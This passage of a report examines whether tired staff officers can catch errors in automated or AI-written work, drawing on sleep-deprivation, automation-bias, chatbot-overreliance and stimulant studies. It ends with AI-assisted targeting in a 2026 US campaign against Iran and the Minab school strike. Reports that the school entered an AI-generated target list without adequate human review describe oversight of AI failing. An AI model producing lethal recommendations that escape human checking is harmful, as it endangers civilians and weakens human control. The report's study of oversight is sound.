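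Rested people in other experiments have sometimes done better than the Berlin day group. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar aid in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. If the true rate at night were 21%, the chance that no more than one of 16 students would follow the wrong diagnosis would still be about 12%. The experiment is therefore less convincing as evidence that one night awake made people more critical of the aid than as evidence that it did not make them much less critical.

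The order of the sessions may also have affected the results. Students given the wrong diagnosis at night had first used the aid a week earlier, by day and rested, whereas those given it by day had first used the aid at 0400 after 20 hours awake. In *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays*, a small experiment on supervising satellites, Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018) found signs that people who learn a task while rested develop better strategies for it. Some of the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day may have picked up poor habits in their first session, when they were short of sleep.

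This problem affects the count of followers more than the figures on checking. Every student's checking was measured in both a day session and a night session, and half the students did the day session first while the rest started with the night session.

### Why tired people might check more

Reichenbach and colleagues explain their result with the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997. According to this model, people under stress or fatigue protect their most important goals by making more effort and letting less important goals slip. The Berlin students kept diagnosing faults correctly, reported more effort and became slower at clicking the icon. The model would also fit the artillery teams that kept up their urgent fire missions but neglected updates nobody asked for.

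Based on the model, however, the Berlin researchers had expected the opposite result. In 1998, Hockey, Wastell and Sauer had tested 16 people on an earlier version of the same simulation, both after normal sleep and after a night without sleep. Sleep loss did not harm the main task, but people switched to less demanding strategies and did worse on the side tasks. They used two interfaces, and these changes appeared only with the one that gave them less control. Sleepy people in this line of research had gathered less information while monitoring the system, so Reichenbach and colleagues thought their own sleepy participants might save effort by trusting the aid.

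The compensatory control model fits both results, which makes it less useful for prediction. It predicts that people will protect their main goal, but not whether they will count checking as part of that goal. The Berlin students probably did, because the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. An officer whose only job at 0400 is to find errors in an annex might behave as the students did, but one who is also running the night shift might drop the review first.

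Reichenbach and colleagues offer two further explanations. One is that sleep-deprived people take fewer risks, as two earlier experiments suggested. But *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports that total sleep deprivation did not change how people felt about risk or losses. The deprivation changed which information they relied on, but not how much they used overall.

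The other explanation is that the students kept themselves busy to stay awake. If so, they would check more only when they had time to spare, and the researchers accept that their finding may apply mainly when the workload is fairly low.

### How the Berlin task made checking easy

Several features of the experiment helped the students, and a staff officer reviewing a draft may have none of them:

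- **A warning.** The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. Seven rested students followed the wrong one anyway, so a warning is not enough by itself.
- **Complete data a click away.** The aid could be wrong, but the gauges gave the students what they needed to find out.
- **Time.** Faults came about once every seven minutes, and a full check took around 20 seconds.
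- **Quick feedback.** The warning light showed after each repair whether the student had found the right fault.
- **Mild sleepiness.** The students' average reaction time rose by only 16 milliseconds, or about 5%. They had missed one night of sleep, and the researchers had excluded extreme evening types.

Checking the sustainment annex differs from the Berlin task in nearly every respect. It takes hours rather than seconds, and no green light comes on afterwards. An officer on a second night without sleep would also be far more impaired than the Berlin students.

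The task was more like checking numbers than judging plausibility, because the evidence against the adviser's wrong diagnosis was in the readings. Looking up more figures, as the students did at night, would not show that the convoy was impossible.

Operators can check every relevant reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues with rested people, some participants followed a wrong diagnosis because they skipped readings, while others saw the contradictory readings and discounted them. A third group appeared to look at the readings without taking them in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing." Sleepiness seems likely to make this more common, but the Berlin experiment cannot show whether it does, because only one person followed the wrong diagnosis at night.

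### Other tests with tired people

No one appears to have repeated the Berlin experiment. An Army study comes closest, although its participants were tired from a long day rather than a lost night. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 drone operators in a simulator. Most had started their day at 0530 and arrived at about 1800. For an hour, an automated aid alerted them to armored vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each sighting. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

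On two standard questionnaires, the two groups trusted the aid about equally. But when the researchers divided the operators by how tired they felt, the gap in trust between the good aid and the poor one was largest among the most tired, at 5.02 points, compared with 1.38 among the moderately tired and 0.41 among the least tired.

This analysis divides 22 people into six groups, so each has fewer than four members on average. It relies on the operators' own reports of trust and tiredness rather than measurements of how carefully they checked the alerts. Wilson and colleagues designed the study to prepare for a later one on fatigue, so the pattern is only a lead for further research.

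Wilson and colleagues note a similar result from Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, an experiment in which people supervised several simulated drones. As the session went on and people tired, those with a less reliable aid depended on it less. Wilson and colleagues suggest that supervising an aid is extra work, so tired people may put their remaining effort into making their own decisions. In Berlin, by contrast, sleepy students did the extra work. Depending less on a good aid could also do harm, because the person loses its help.

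Sleep loss had the opposite effect in an experiment where people could not check the advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues asked 96 students, 46 of whom had been awake for 24 hours, to estimate flight distances between European cities. After each estimate, the students saw one from one of two advisers and could revise their own. They knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people on the task and the other 52nd.

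The researchers measured how far each student's answer moved towards the advice. A student who first said 400 kilometers, was advised 500 and changed to 440 had moved 40% of the way. On average, sleep-deprived students moved 43% of the way and rested students 34%.

| Adviser | Adviser's average error | Movement, sleep-deprived | Movement, rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | 16% | 53% | 47% |
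| Ranked 52nd | 55% | 34% | 22% |

Only the difference for the weaker adviser was statistically significant. That adviser was no better than the sleep-deprived students, whose first estimates were off by an average of 52%. Yielding to the advice made some sense, because combining two rough estimates often gives a better one, and on average the students' answers improved slightly even with the weaker adviser. But the result shows that tired people do not always become more skeptical. The students had nothing to look up, so they could only decide how much to trust the adviser.

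The experiments differ in other ways too. Häusser and colleagues used human advisers and told the students how good the advisers were, while the Berlin students had a machine with a long record of being right. The ability to check the advice is a plausible reason for the opposite results, but only an experiment that varied it directly could confirm this.

There may be more evidence that has not been published. TRACLabs' *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue* describes a project in which rested and sleep-deprived people supervised a NASA robot on a simulated planetary mission. Mass General Brigham's *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, a clinical-trial registry entry, lists a trial on automation use and trust as completed with 22 participants, but a search found no published results from it.

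Supervising automation can also make people sleepier. NASA researchers found that the passive role in partly automated driving could leave drivers more susceptible to sleepiness, especially when they were already short of sleep. The Berlin students had to click an icon twice a minute and record a number every minute. An officer reading a long machine-written draft would have less to do and might find it harder to stay awake.

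### Experts who follow wrong advice

Experienced people can show automation bias even when they are not tired. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An experienced logistics officer might therefore catch more errors in a bad draft than a new officer would, but would probably still accept some.

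Advice can also stop people from considering something it leaves out. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport in a simulated scenario. One of eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover without considering the traffic there, compared with six of eight who received an AI recommendation for it. With two other forms of AI support, the figures were four and three of eight. These groups are even smaller than the Berlin ones, but the type of mistake is relevant to staff work, where a planner's draft that presents one route as the answer doesn't prompt the reader to ask about the road.

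Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on command-and-control decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a single best option. In the Berlin night experiment, however, the more automated version of the aid did not lead more operators to follow wrong advice.

### Faulty answers from a language model

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot. They did not test sleep loss. Participants worked on seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, like those in the false-confession experiment. They could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

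In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they opened on just over half the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles where they never opened it. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

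The 79.8% figure may not apply to officers who have to review a finished AI draft whether or not they want help. People who opened the chatbot had chosen to ask for help, so they may have been less sure of their own answers than people who did not.

In another experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Among participants who opened the chatbot, those with the bonus and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group.

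Participants with the bonus and feedback also rejected fewer of the chatbot's correct answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Counting rejected wrong answers as hits and rejected correct answers as false alarms gives these rough values for sensitivity (d') and bias (c), calculated from the group averages:

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
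| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Without the bonus and feedback, people who opened the chatbot could barely tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The two incentives made people much better at this but only slightly more willing to reject answers overall. Shaw and Nave introduced both together, so it is unclear which one helped. If it was the feedback, a headquarters would find it hard to copy, because officers rarely learn of their mistakes so quickly.

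In an experiment with 485 participants, a deadline made people less accurate. When the chatbot was available, those with 30 seconds per puzzle solved 38.9%, compared with 51.9% for those without a limit. The deadline did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad, and even without it they accepted most of the wrong answers they requested from the chatbot.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow wrong answers. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a similar pattern. They asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. People with more positive attitudes to AI did worse if they thought the guidance came from AI, but trust in people made no difference for those who thought it came from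 humans.

Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the puzzles demonstrated cognitive surrender clearly but did not cover all the ways people use AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial that found the same tendency in work closer to the participants' jobs. Physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

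### Would a tired officer check a machine's draft?

The Berlin students and the chatbot users could both have found the errors, but in different ways. A Berlin student had to click on a few gauges and compare them with a known pattern. A chatbot user had to doubt an answer that looked right and work out another. A staff officer checking an AI draft can find a swapped digit by looking up the figure, but has to doubt what the draft says to catch the impossible convoy.

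A language model may also give its reader fewer warning signs than a simple diagnostic aid does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language models cannot reliably indicate how uncertain they are. It adds that effortless interfaces, and organizations that treat AI as an authority, can encourage people to rely on it too much.

A polished annex may also seem more accurate to a tired officer than it is. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, people who had not slept rated an unattractive refrigerator lower in quality than rested people did, which suggests that they judged more by appearance. Nobody has tested this with documents, and the finding may not apply to the layout of a fuel table.

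The experiments with tired people suggest that the effort a check takes matters a great deal. After one night awake, people checked a machine more carefully when the evidence was a click away, and relied more on an adviser when they had nothing to look up. An AI draft could fall anywhere between these cases. If each figure links to its source report, an officer at 0400 can check it almost as easily as the Berlin students checked a gauge. If finding the source means searching three databases and calling a battalion, the officer is closer to the students guessing flight distances.

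## What caffeine, naps and shifts restore

Linking each figure in a draft to its source makes checking easier, but a tired officer still has to read the draft and think about it. A headquarters can also try to reduce tiredness with stimulants, naps or shifts. Experiments show that stimulants can make people alert again without improving their decisions, which is especially relevant to document review.

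### Three stimulants on the second and third nights

Wesensten, Killgore and their colleagues at Walter Reed compared single doses of 600 mg of caffeine (the amount in several cups of coffee), 20 mg of dextroamphetamine and 400 mg of modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness.

*Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005) describes an experiment in which 48 young adults stayed awake for 85 hours. At 2350 on the third night, after 64 hours awake, groups of 12 took caffeine, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. All three drugs made people more alert and faster on the psychomotor vigilance test, and they worked equally well for about two to four hours. An officer who took one of them just before midnight might have lost some of the benefit by 0400.

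In *Effects of dextroamphetamine, caffeine and modafinil on psychomotor vigilance test performance* (2008), Killgore, Rupp and colleagues gave the same doses to 53 adults after 44 hours awake. *Gambling when sleep deprived* (2012) describes 54 people who took the same drugs, also after 44 hours awake, and then played a card game. The two papers probably describe the same volunteers, so the table combines their results.

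| | Caffeine | Modafinil | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction speed and lapses | Better than placebo | Better than placebo | Better than placebo |
| Duration of the benefit | Shortest | In between | Longest |
| People reporting side effects | Most | About the same as placebo | Fewer than caffeine |
| Recovery sleep | No harm reported | No harm reported | Disturbed |
| Choices in the card game | No better than placebo | No better than placebo | No better than placebo |

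The Walter Reed volunteers played a game much like the one in which Harrison and Horne's sleep-deprived players kept choosing from losing packs of cards. When rested, the volunteers learned to avoid the losing packs, but they did worse after 23 and 46 hours awake. At 46 hours, those who had taken a drug felt less sleepy and reacted faster than those on placebo, but their choices were no better. Their choices returned to normal after a night of sleep.

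*Caffeine effects on risky decision making after 75 hours of sleep deprivation* (2007) also found no significant effect from repeated doses of caffeine after 51 or 75 hours awake. Twelve of its 26 volunteers took four 200 mg doses each night, the last one three hours before the decision-making game. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A different test of risk-taking gave more encouraging results. In AASM's *Caffeine intake prevents risk taking after extreme sleep deprivation*, Killgore describes 25 people who took this test. After three days awake, those without caffeine became more impulsive, while those who had taken it each night did not.

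At 45 to 50 hours awake, people on modafinil or dextroamphetamine also solved one planning puzzle in fewer moves than people on placebo, while only caffeine reduced the number of moves on another. In a card-sorting test, people on modafinil were the least likely to keep following an old rule after it had changed. A similar error would be an officer approving last week's convoy timing for this week's route. But each group had only 12 to 16 people, and with three drugs and several scores to compare, some differences could have arisen by chance. In the 64-hour trial, caffeine and modafinil improved some tests of planning and control, and dextroamphetamine seemed to make others worse.

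### Why an alert officer may still miss the convoy

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during sleep loss and increases sleepiness. It should therefore help officers catch errors they would miss by drifting off, such as the missing escort on line 143. Questioning the one-hour convoy takes more than staying awake. In the card game, people became alert but did not regain the ability to learn from bad results.

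In *Study: Don’t count on caffeine to fight sleep deprivation* (2021), Brooks describes a test closer to working through a document. More than 275 people took a simple attention test and a "placekeeping" test, which required them to complete steps in order without skipping or repeating any. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* that caffeine significantly improved performance only on the attention test. If the same is true of staff work, an officer who takes a phone call halfway through a list could return to it alert but resume at the wrong line.

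Caffeine reduced false memories in the word-list experiment described earlier, so it may help people reject some errors that look plausible. No stimulant trial has tested this with documents.

How alert people feel is not a reliable sign of what has recovered. In the card-game experiment, people felt less sleepy but still chose badly. In Kamimori's *Multiple caffeine doses maintain vigilance during early morning operations*, people given 200 mg of caffeine every two hours kept their vigilance at its normal level through a night awake, but felt as sleepy as those on placebo. Officers on caffeine could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well they are working.

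Wang and colleagues pooled seven trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived military personnel. Caffeine improved vigilance and response speed by 0.73 standard deviations, complex thinking by 0.54 and military tasks by 0.45. The estimate for complex thinking is imprecise, ranging from 0.16 to 0.93, so caffeine may help complex thinking as much as it helps vigilance.

However, much of what was counted as complex thinking in the seven trials was speed, such as how long people took to answer logic questions correctly. The logic results came from *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, a trial of 20 Special Forces soldiers who worked for three nights and could sleep for four hours each afternoon. An officer who reasons faster can check more of an annex before a deadline, but may still accept the same false claims. In another of the trials, caffeine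 restored how quickly riflemen engaged targets after 22 hours awake, but not their precision.

### When caffeine wears off

In *Multiple caffeine doses maintain vigilance, attention, complex motor sequence expression* (2020), Killgore and Kamimori tested repeated caffeine doses on 23 enlisted personnel who went 77 hours without sleep. They all chewed gum at 0100, 0300, 0500 and 0700 each night. Twelve received 200 mg of caffeine in each dose, and the other 11 received a placebo. The participants took a five-minute version of the vigilance test 141 times. When someone failed to respond for five to eight seconds, a researcher spoke to them, then spoke again, and finally tapped them on the shoulder.

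| Length of lapse | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 seconds | Fewer with caffeine | No advantage | No advantage |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Fewer with caffeine | Fewer with caffeine | Fewer with caffeine |
| Over 10 seconds | No advantage | Fewer with caffeine | No advantage |

The caffeine group reacted faster than the placebo group on all three nights, but both groups slowed down. Caffeine also helped people keep up their speed on a puzzle they had practiced until they could solve it almost perfectly. It is therefore probably more useful for a familiar drill than for an unfamiliar problem, and more dependable on the first night than on the third.

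These volunteers normally consumed an average of 12 mg of caffeine a day, much less than a cup of coffee contains. Wang and colleagues note that regular users often respond less to caffeine, so the same dose may do less for officers who drink coffee all day.

Caffeine also becomes less effective over several nights of short sleep. Safety+Health's *Sleep-deprived for several days?* describes a Walter Reed experiment in which 48 adults slept five hours a night for five nights and took 200 mg of caffeine or a placebo twice a day. Caffeine improved reaction times for the first two days but not the last three.

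Some experiments found that caffeine had its greatest effect after one hour and others after two to four, according to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*. Coffee at 0350 may therefore do little for an order due at 0430, although caffeine gum acts faster than a capsule. Caffeine can also affect the sleep that follows, as Pauchon, Beauchamps and colleagues (2024) found in *Caffeine Intake Alters Recovery Sleep after Sleep Deprivation*, a French military study of 41 people kept awake for 38 hours. An officer who takes it late in a night shift may sleep worse the next morning.

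### Naps, and waking someone to sign an order

Stimulants can hide the need for sleep for a few hours, but only sleep removes it. In their 1987 review for the Army, Belenky and colleagues recommend naps as long as the situation allows, adding up to at least four or five hours of sleep in every 24. They prefer one unbroken period and consider naps of 10 to 30 minutes a poor substitute. But they cite later experiments by Haslam in which four separate one-hour naps restored people as well as four continuous hours of sleep. Splitting sleep may do less harm than losing it, provided people have a quieter place to nap than the command post.

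Belenky and colleagues cite experiments in which naps at the start of a period without sleep protected performance better than later naps, whatever the time of day. Once people are already tired, the time of day matters more. In a 1984 experiment by Gillberg, a one-hour nap at 0430 improved reaction time and reduced sleepiness more than one at 2100.

Naps in the hours before dawn also cause the worst sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. It is more severe after deep sleep, and people short of sleep get a lot of deep sleep even in a brief nap. In some experiments, people woken from recovery sleep did no better at first than people who had not slept, and in others they did worse. An officer woken at 0400 to approve an order might therefore check it less well for the first half hour than one who had stayed awake. If the officer naps from midnight to 0200 instead, the grogginess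 has two hours to pass before the order needs approval.

Caffeine can help with grogginess after a nap if it is already in the body on waking. Van Dongen, Price and colleagues (2001), in *Caffeine eliminates psychomotor vigilance deficits from sleep inertia*, studied 28 people over 88 hours that included seven two-hour naps. Those who took low doses of caffeine throughout the last 66 hours did not show the usual slowing on a vigilance test after waking. Coffee drunk on waking may act too late to have the same effect. The test measures reaction speed, so it does not show whether someone is ready to judge a plan.

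A nap only partly restores performance after a large sleep loss. Belenky and colleagues estimate that after 36 to 48 hours of continuous work, four or more hours of sleep raises performance from about 50% of normal to about 75%. For full recovery, they recommend 12 hours off, including 8 to 10 hours of sleep, or 24 hours off with about 15 hours of sleep if the workload was heavy. Recovery from a week of short nights can take even longer.

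### Sleeping longer beforehand

Many people could start an operation better rested than they usually are. Belenky and colleagues describe a test in which people lie down in a dark, quiet room during the day and try to fall asleep. Young adults who have slept a typical seven and a half hours fall asleep in 10 to 12 minutes. After one or two nights of nine hours and 45 minutes, they are still awake when the test ends at 20 minutes.

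Belenky and colleagues recommend 12 hours off duty just before a long period of work. They expect this rest to delay the decline in performance, though they do not think people can store sleep. They also warn that troops often lose sleep during the two or three days of preparation before they deploy, when extra rest could help them most.

Sleeping longer before a period of sleep loss may protect attention more than other abilities. Rabat, Arnal and colleagues (2019), in *Limited Benefit of Sleep Extension on Cognitive Deficits During Total Sleep Deprivation*, cite research linking longer sleep to better alertness and sustained attention during later sleep loss. In their own experiment, 14 men went without sleep twice, once after spending 9.8 hours a night in bed and once after 8.2 hours. The extra sleep had limited benefit on tests of working memory and of holding back a response. With so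 few men, the experiment may have missed a larger benefit, but the contrast between attention and these other abilities resembles the one in the caffeine trials.

### Trading sleep for working hours

Shifts give people time to sleep but leave fewer of them at work at any one time. They can still increase output. Belenky and colleagues describe a 1989 artillery model that McNally and colleagues based on laboratory data rather than observations of real units. In the model, units that slept less produced more for two or three days and less after that.

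A unit that sleeps less can stay ahead in total output somewhat longer than in daily output. Suppose one unit sleeps seven hours and works 17 hours a day at a steady rate, while another sleeps four hours and works 20. If the second unit's hourly output falls each day by 6% of its starting level, its daily output drops below the first unit's on the fourth day, roughly as in the model. The table measures output in hours of rested work.

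| Day | Seven hours of sleep | Four hours of sleep | Running lead of the four-hour unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 17 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 17 | 17.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 17 | 16.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 17 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 17 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 17 | 12.8 | −4.2 |

In this example, cutting sleep yields more correct work only if the operation ends within five days. Even then, the calculation may overstate a tired staff's usefulness, because it counts only correct work and a wrong target list can do far more harm than a missing one.

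In 1987, Belenky and colleagues doubted that the Army could put all its soldiers on shifts, but they recommended staffing command posts with enough people for shifts. They favored 12 hours on and 12 off under light or moderate workloads, because this schedule allows seven to nine hours of sleep and is easy to organize. They also suggested staggering the shifts in a tactical operations center, so that some people who know the situation are always present when others arrive. They advised against alternating eight hours on with eight off, which moves work to different hours each day and disrupts the body clock.

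People on a night shift still have to work through the circadian low. Belenky and colleagues estimate that people need three to five days to begin adapting to night work and three to four weeks to adapt fully. But sleep makes the low much less harmful. Belenky and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which performance varied by 20 to 40% over the day in sleep-deprived people, compared with about 10% in rested people.

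### Predicting performance from sleep

Fatigue-prediction models are meant to help commanders plan sleep and shifts. *A Collaborative Study of Sleep, Performance and Health Relationships* (Belenky and Van Dongen, 2005) reprints a Walter Reed article that describes the method. A wrist device records arm movements, and software uses them to estimate when the wearer was asleep. A model then predicts performance from this sleep history.

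The sleep-pressure formulas given earlier illustrate the first part of such a calculation. The table applies them to an officer who got up at 0600 and has to approve an order 46 hours later, at 0400 on the second night.

| Sleep during the 46 hours | Sleep pressure at 0400 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| 2000 to 2200 on the second evening | 0.68 |
| Midnight to 0200 on the second night | 0.61 |
| 2000 to midnight on the second evening | 0.47 |

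To predict performance, a model must also add the effect of the body clock and convert the result into an expected test score, because sleep pressure alone would overestimate performance. According to the formulas, the four-hour nap leaves the officer at midnight with the sleep pressure of someone six hours into a normal day, but Belenky and colleagues estimate that performance after such a sleep is only 75% of normal. Developers therefore have to fit their models to people's actual test scores.

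The effect of sleep loss is harder to predict for individuals than for groups, because some people decline far more than others. If response speeds in a group followed a bell curve, even a perfect prediction of the group's average would be off by more than one standard deviation for about a third of its members. People may also respond differently to the same remedy. Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, report lasting differences between people in how much modafinil helps.

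The Walter Reed article proposed to deal with this by adjusting the predictions to fit each soldier's results on short reaction tests. The watch would show the predictions to the soldier and send them to commanders, who could plan sleep much as they plan fuel. But the model was still under development, and the article gives no figures for its accuracy. Belenky and Van Dongen were planning field studies of doctors, police officers and aircrews to help develop and validate such models.

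In the article, reaction test results correlated with vigilance on a firing range and with detection of enemy movement during an urban exercise. There is no comparable result for reviewing plans, so these models seem better suited to arranging shifts than to deciding whether one officer is fit to approve an order.

### What the Army advised, and whether units comply

The 1987 report came out of an Army study of continuous operations. Belenky and colleagues wanted to change the meaning of "sleep discipline" from managing with as little sleep as possible to making sure that people get enough, much as "water discipline" had come to mean drinking enough. Much of their advice applies directly to staffs:

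- Commanders should issue a plan for work, rest and sleep, and follow it themselves.
- A second in command should be able to run the battle while the commander sleeps.
- Orders should be simple and, where possible, in writing. People should repeat them back.
- After 24 to 36 hours without sleep, a second person should check decisions and calculations.
- Units should mix rested people with tired ones.

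They recommended a second person because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is more true of lapses than of errors like the impossible convoy, as the earlier comparison of two readers showed.

Belenky and colleagues also advise giving the most tired people self-paced work, because sleep loss harms it less. A headquarters should apply this advice with care, since the jobs that tired artillery teams tended to drop were self-paced. An officer who reviews an annex without a deadline may make fewer errors per line, but somebody should confirm that the officer has read every line.

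Training without sleep does not make people more resistant to sleep loss, according to the report. It is useful because it shows commanders which people and skills hold up poorly. The report recommends practicing complex tasks until they are almost automatic. This should help more with routine number checks than with questioning an unusual claim.

The evidence suggests that compliance is poor. Belenky and colleagues complained in 1987 that soldiers needlessly woke one another in most field exercises, and wrote, "We are our own worst enemy here." The later surveys of officers and leaders suggest that few units briefed their people on a sleep plan and few leaders encouraged sleep. These surveys do not show how often staffs have a second person check a tired officer's work, which is the rule most relevant to document review.

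## Tired staffs as the only check on AI-written staff work

When Belenky and colleagues advised the Army to have a second person check a tired officer's work, they assumed that a person had done the work. In 2026 the United States fought a war using software that helps produce target lists far faster than a staff could alone. Officials have described what the software did in some detail but have published very little about who checked its output.

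### Targeting in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir data platform to which the rocket artillery brigade had uploaded its sleep records. Maven gives staffs access to Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

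A person familiar with the military's use of Claude described a more modest role to The Independent, saying that Claude helps people absorb large numbers of intelligence reports quickly but people decide what to strike. Both accounts can be true, because a model that summarizes reports and ranks possible targets influences what an approving officer sees, even if the officer makes every decision.

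In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In a video that KTVZ describes, he showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for leaders to consider. Staffs previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

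The software also reduces the number of people involved. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSET expects comparable gains in supplying ammunition to artillery units and in planning daily air sorties.

### AI and Pentagon paperwork

Ordinary staff work seems to have changed less. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) describes the Pentagon's action officers, who write its papers, build its charts and coordinate between its offices. Their work has five stages: a requirement arrives, somebody assigns it, an officer analyzes the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and somebody follows it through. Canter, who has done this job, writes that action officers perform essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1956.

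Stanley's figures suggest faster change. By May, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed agents. Some agents search federal law, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict. But these counts do not measure how much staff work the users and agents do. Only about 30,000 people had received training through the platform, or one for every 40 users.

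US Indo-Pacific Command is developing the project closest to the sustainment annex, a tool to support decisions about supply and risk. Neither Stanley nor Canter reports that agents already write complete annexes for a headquarters in combat, so that part of the problem is still partly in the future.

### Who checked the output, and how rested they were

Military doctrine makes people responsible for the result. Global Security Review points to the Army's targeting manual, which gives commanders final approval, and describes a process in which analysts verify intelligence and lawyers review it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

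These statements do not show how closely anyone looked at each target. Just Security describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what the military could process before Maven, and questions how much scrutiny was realistic. Reviewing that many in a day would have taken 42 people working around the clock at an hour per target, or three at four minutes per target. Planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began. Nobody outside the military can tell which figure is closer without knowing how many reviewers there were or how long they spent.

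Members of Congress have had trouble finding out how much people oversee the military's use of AI. House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether people review AI output and at what point, according to Common Dreams. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he did not know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes: "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it."

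On September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, heard five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that they warned that human approval may not ensure human control. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists accountability, civilian protection and the erosion of human control among the concerns, but not fatigue.

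Stanley mentions fatigue as a reason to automate. When the Maven project began in 2017, intelligence analysts typically spent 16 hours a day watching drone video for small anomalies. Software that alerts analysts to possible objects should help with this kind of vigilance task. But Stanley gives no working hours or sleep figures for the people who reviewed Maven's output in 2026, and a search found none elsewhere, so it is unclear whether they were tired.

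### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, although lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

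Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime."

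In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the investigation blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that report, but its headline goes further than the findings, which list AI as one of several causes. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. AI's role was still unresolved on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

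The evidence therefore does not show that an AI error caused the strike. It also gives no reason to blame fatigue, since no available account reports how long the people who approved the target had been awake.

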